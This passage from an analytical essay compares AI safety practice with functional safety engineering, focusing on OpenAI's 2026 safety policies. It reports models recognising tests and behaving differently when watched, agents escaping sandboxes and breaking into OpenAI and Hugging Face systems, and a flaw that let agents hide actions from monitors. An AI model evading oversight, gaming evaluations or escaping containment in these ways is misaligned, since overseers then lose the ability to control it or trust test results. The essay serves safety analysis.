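The developer can limit the number of attempts by closing an account after three blocked requests. An attacker then has a 6% chance of success with one account and a 70% chance with 20, so the protection depends largely on how hard it is to open accounts. Khlaaf would treat such misuse as a type of hazard in the safety assessment, but she doesn't say how to estimate its likelihood, and testing the filter can't determine it.

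### New capabilities and recognisable tests

Developers may also discover what a model can do only after training it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use in ways its evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and restored limited access. In the terms of ISO 21448, it moved scenarios from unknown to known. It also concluded that evaluations should match real use, including the length of the tasks. Developers can learn little from a ten-minute test about an agent that works for days, because the agent has far more opportunities to do something unwanted.

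Carmakers already deal with systems that meet situations their designers didn't anticipate. A pedestrian detector that meets an unfamiliar scene only outputs a wrong classification, but an agent built on a frontier model may use an ability its developers didn't anticipate to reach systems that the hazard analysis didn't cover.

Functional safety has less experience with components that can detect when they are being tested. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns that models may behave well when they detect an alignment test and differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a dangerous action. The zero-failure formula puts its failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the model detected 90% of the tests and behaved well for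 that reason, only the other 300 count and the limit rises to 1%, and if it detected all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its failure rate in real use.

More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model may recognise those too. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI tells developers in its September 2026 guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work. This is sensible, but the tracking can miss a model that recognises a test without showing it.

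### What OpenAI has borrowed

OpenAI's recent policies use several functional safety concepts, though often without the part that would let an outsider check the result:

| Concept | OpenAI's version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities | Hazards of particular uses |
| Graded rigour | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | How often a safeguard may fail |
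| Safety case | Structured argument before a training run | Deployment, which the September guidelines exclude |
| Layers of protection | Sandboxes, monitoring, alignment | How often the layers fail together |
| Safe state | Pausing a model | Actions it has already taken |
| Independent assessment | Some outside reviews | Who can block a release |

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models that reach High capability need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before they are deployed. Models that reach Critical capability also need such safeguards during development. Unlike a SIL, these levels grade the model rather than the safeguard, and they leave what counts as sufficient to judgement.

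In November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, under which developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before going further. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This is rather like setting the SIL of a robot's guard by the power of the robot's motor, without considering who works beside it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI's perplexity values come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

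The safety case is the concept borrowed most directly from functional safety. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, companies should write one before frontier reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review it and be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the processes OpenAI had introduced by 18 November.

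A carmaker's safety case usually describes a finished detector. A safety case for a training run has to be made before the resulting model exists, so it must rest mainly on containment, monitoring and experience with earlier models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the guidelines also ask for dissents and a record of remaining risk, which resemble the defeaters in Assurance 2.0. He considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

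The reviewers with a veto all work for the developer. UL 4600 also permits in-house assessors, but Trail of Bits, the security company that published Khlaaf's paper, urged the US government to treat independence as a pillar of auditing. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that its plan would have CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, test models without the power to approve or block them. The plan has no equivalent of an assessor's power to refuse to certify a SIL 2 guard.

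OpenAI's incident reports resemble the near-miss reports that safety engineers value, because an incident qualifies for disclosure even if it caused no harm (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). But the company acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others had reported them (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026), so the reports can't yet be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

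### Do the layers fail together?

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on internet access and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and expanded its monitoring.

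OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity with the new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Like Uber's re-simulation of the Tempe crash, the replay tested a fix on the event that prompted it, and the recorded agents couldn't react to the new monitor. The result suggests that a working second layer would have left time to intervene in July, but it doesn't show that the two layers fail independently.

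Better evidence on that comes from an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. If half of all escapes also hid the agent from the monitor, even a perfect monitor could catch at most half of them.

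An agent, unlike a bad batch of contactors, can search for a path through every safety layer, and what it learns from getting past one may help it get past the next. A model that has learned to deceive may also defeat alignment and monitoring at once, since, according to OpenAI, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

The stop function is closer to conventional practice. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes OpenAI's "Control Room", which can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order without relying on each project to build its own shutdown. Under the guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. When an alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that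 the alert is false.

These rules default to the safe state when people are unsure, as a good guard does. But the designer of the robot guard can base times on walking speed, and these rules have no similar basis for theirs. Nobody can yet calculate how long an escaped agent needs to do harm, and the next one may take much less than 30 hours.
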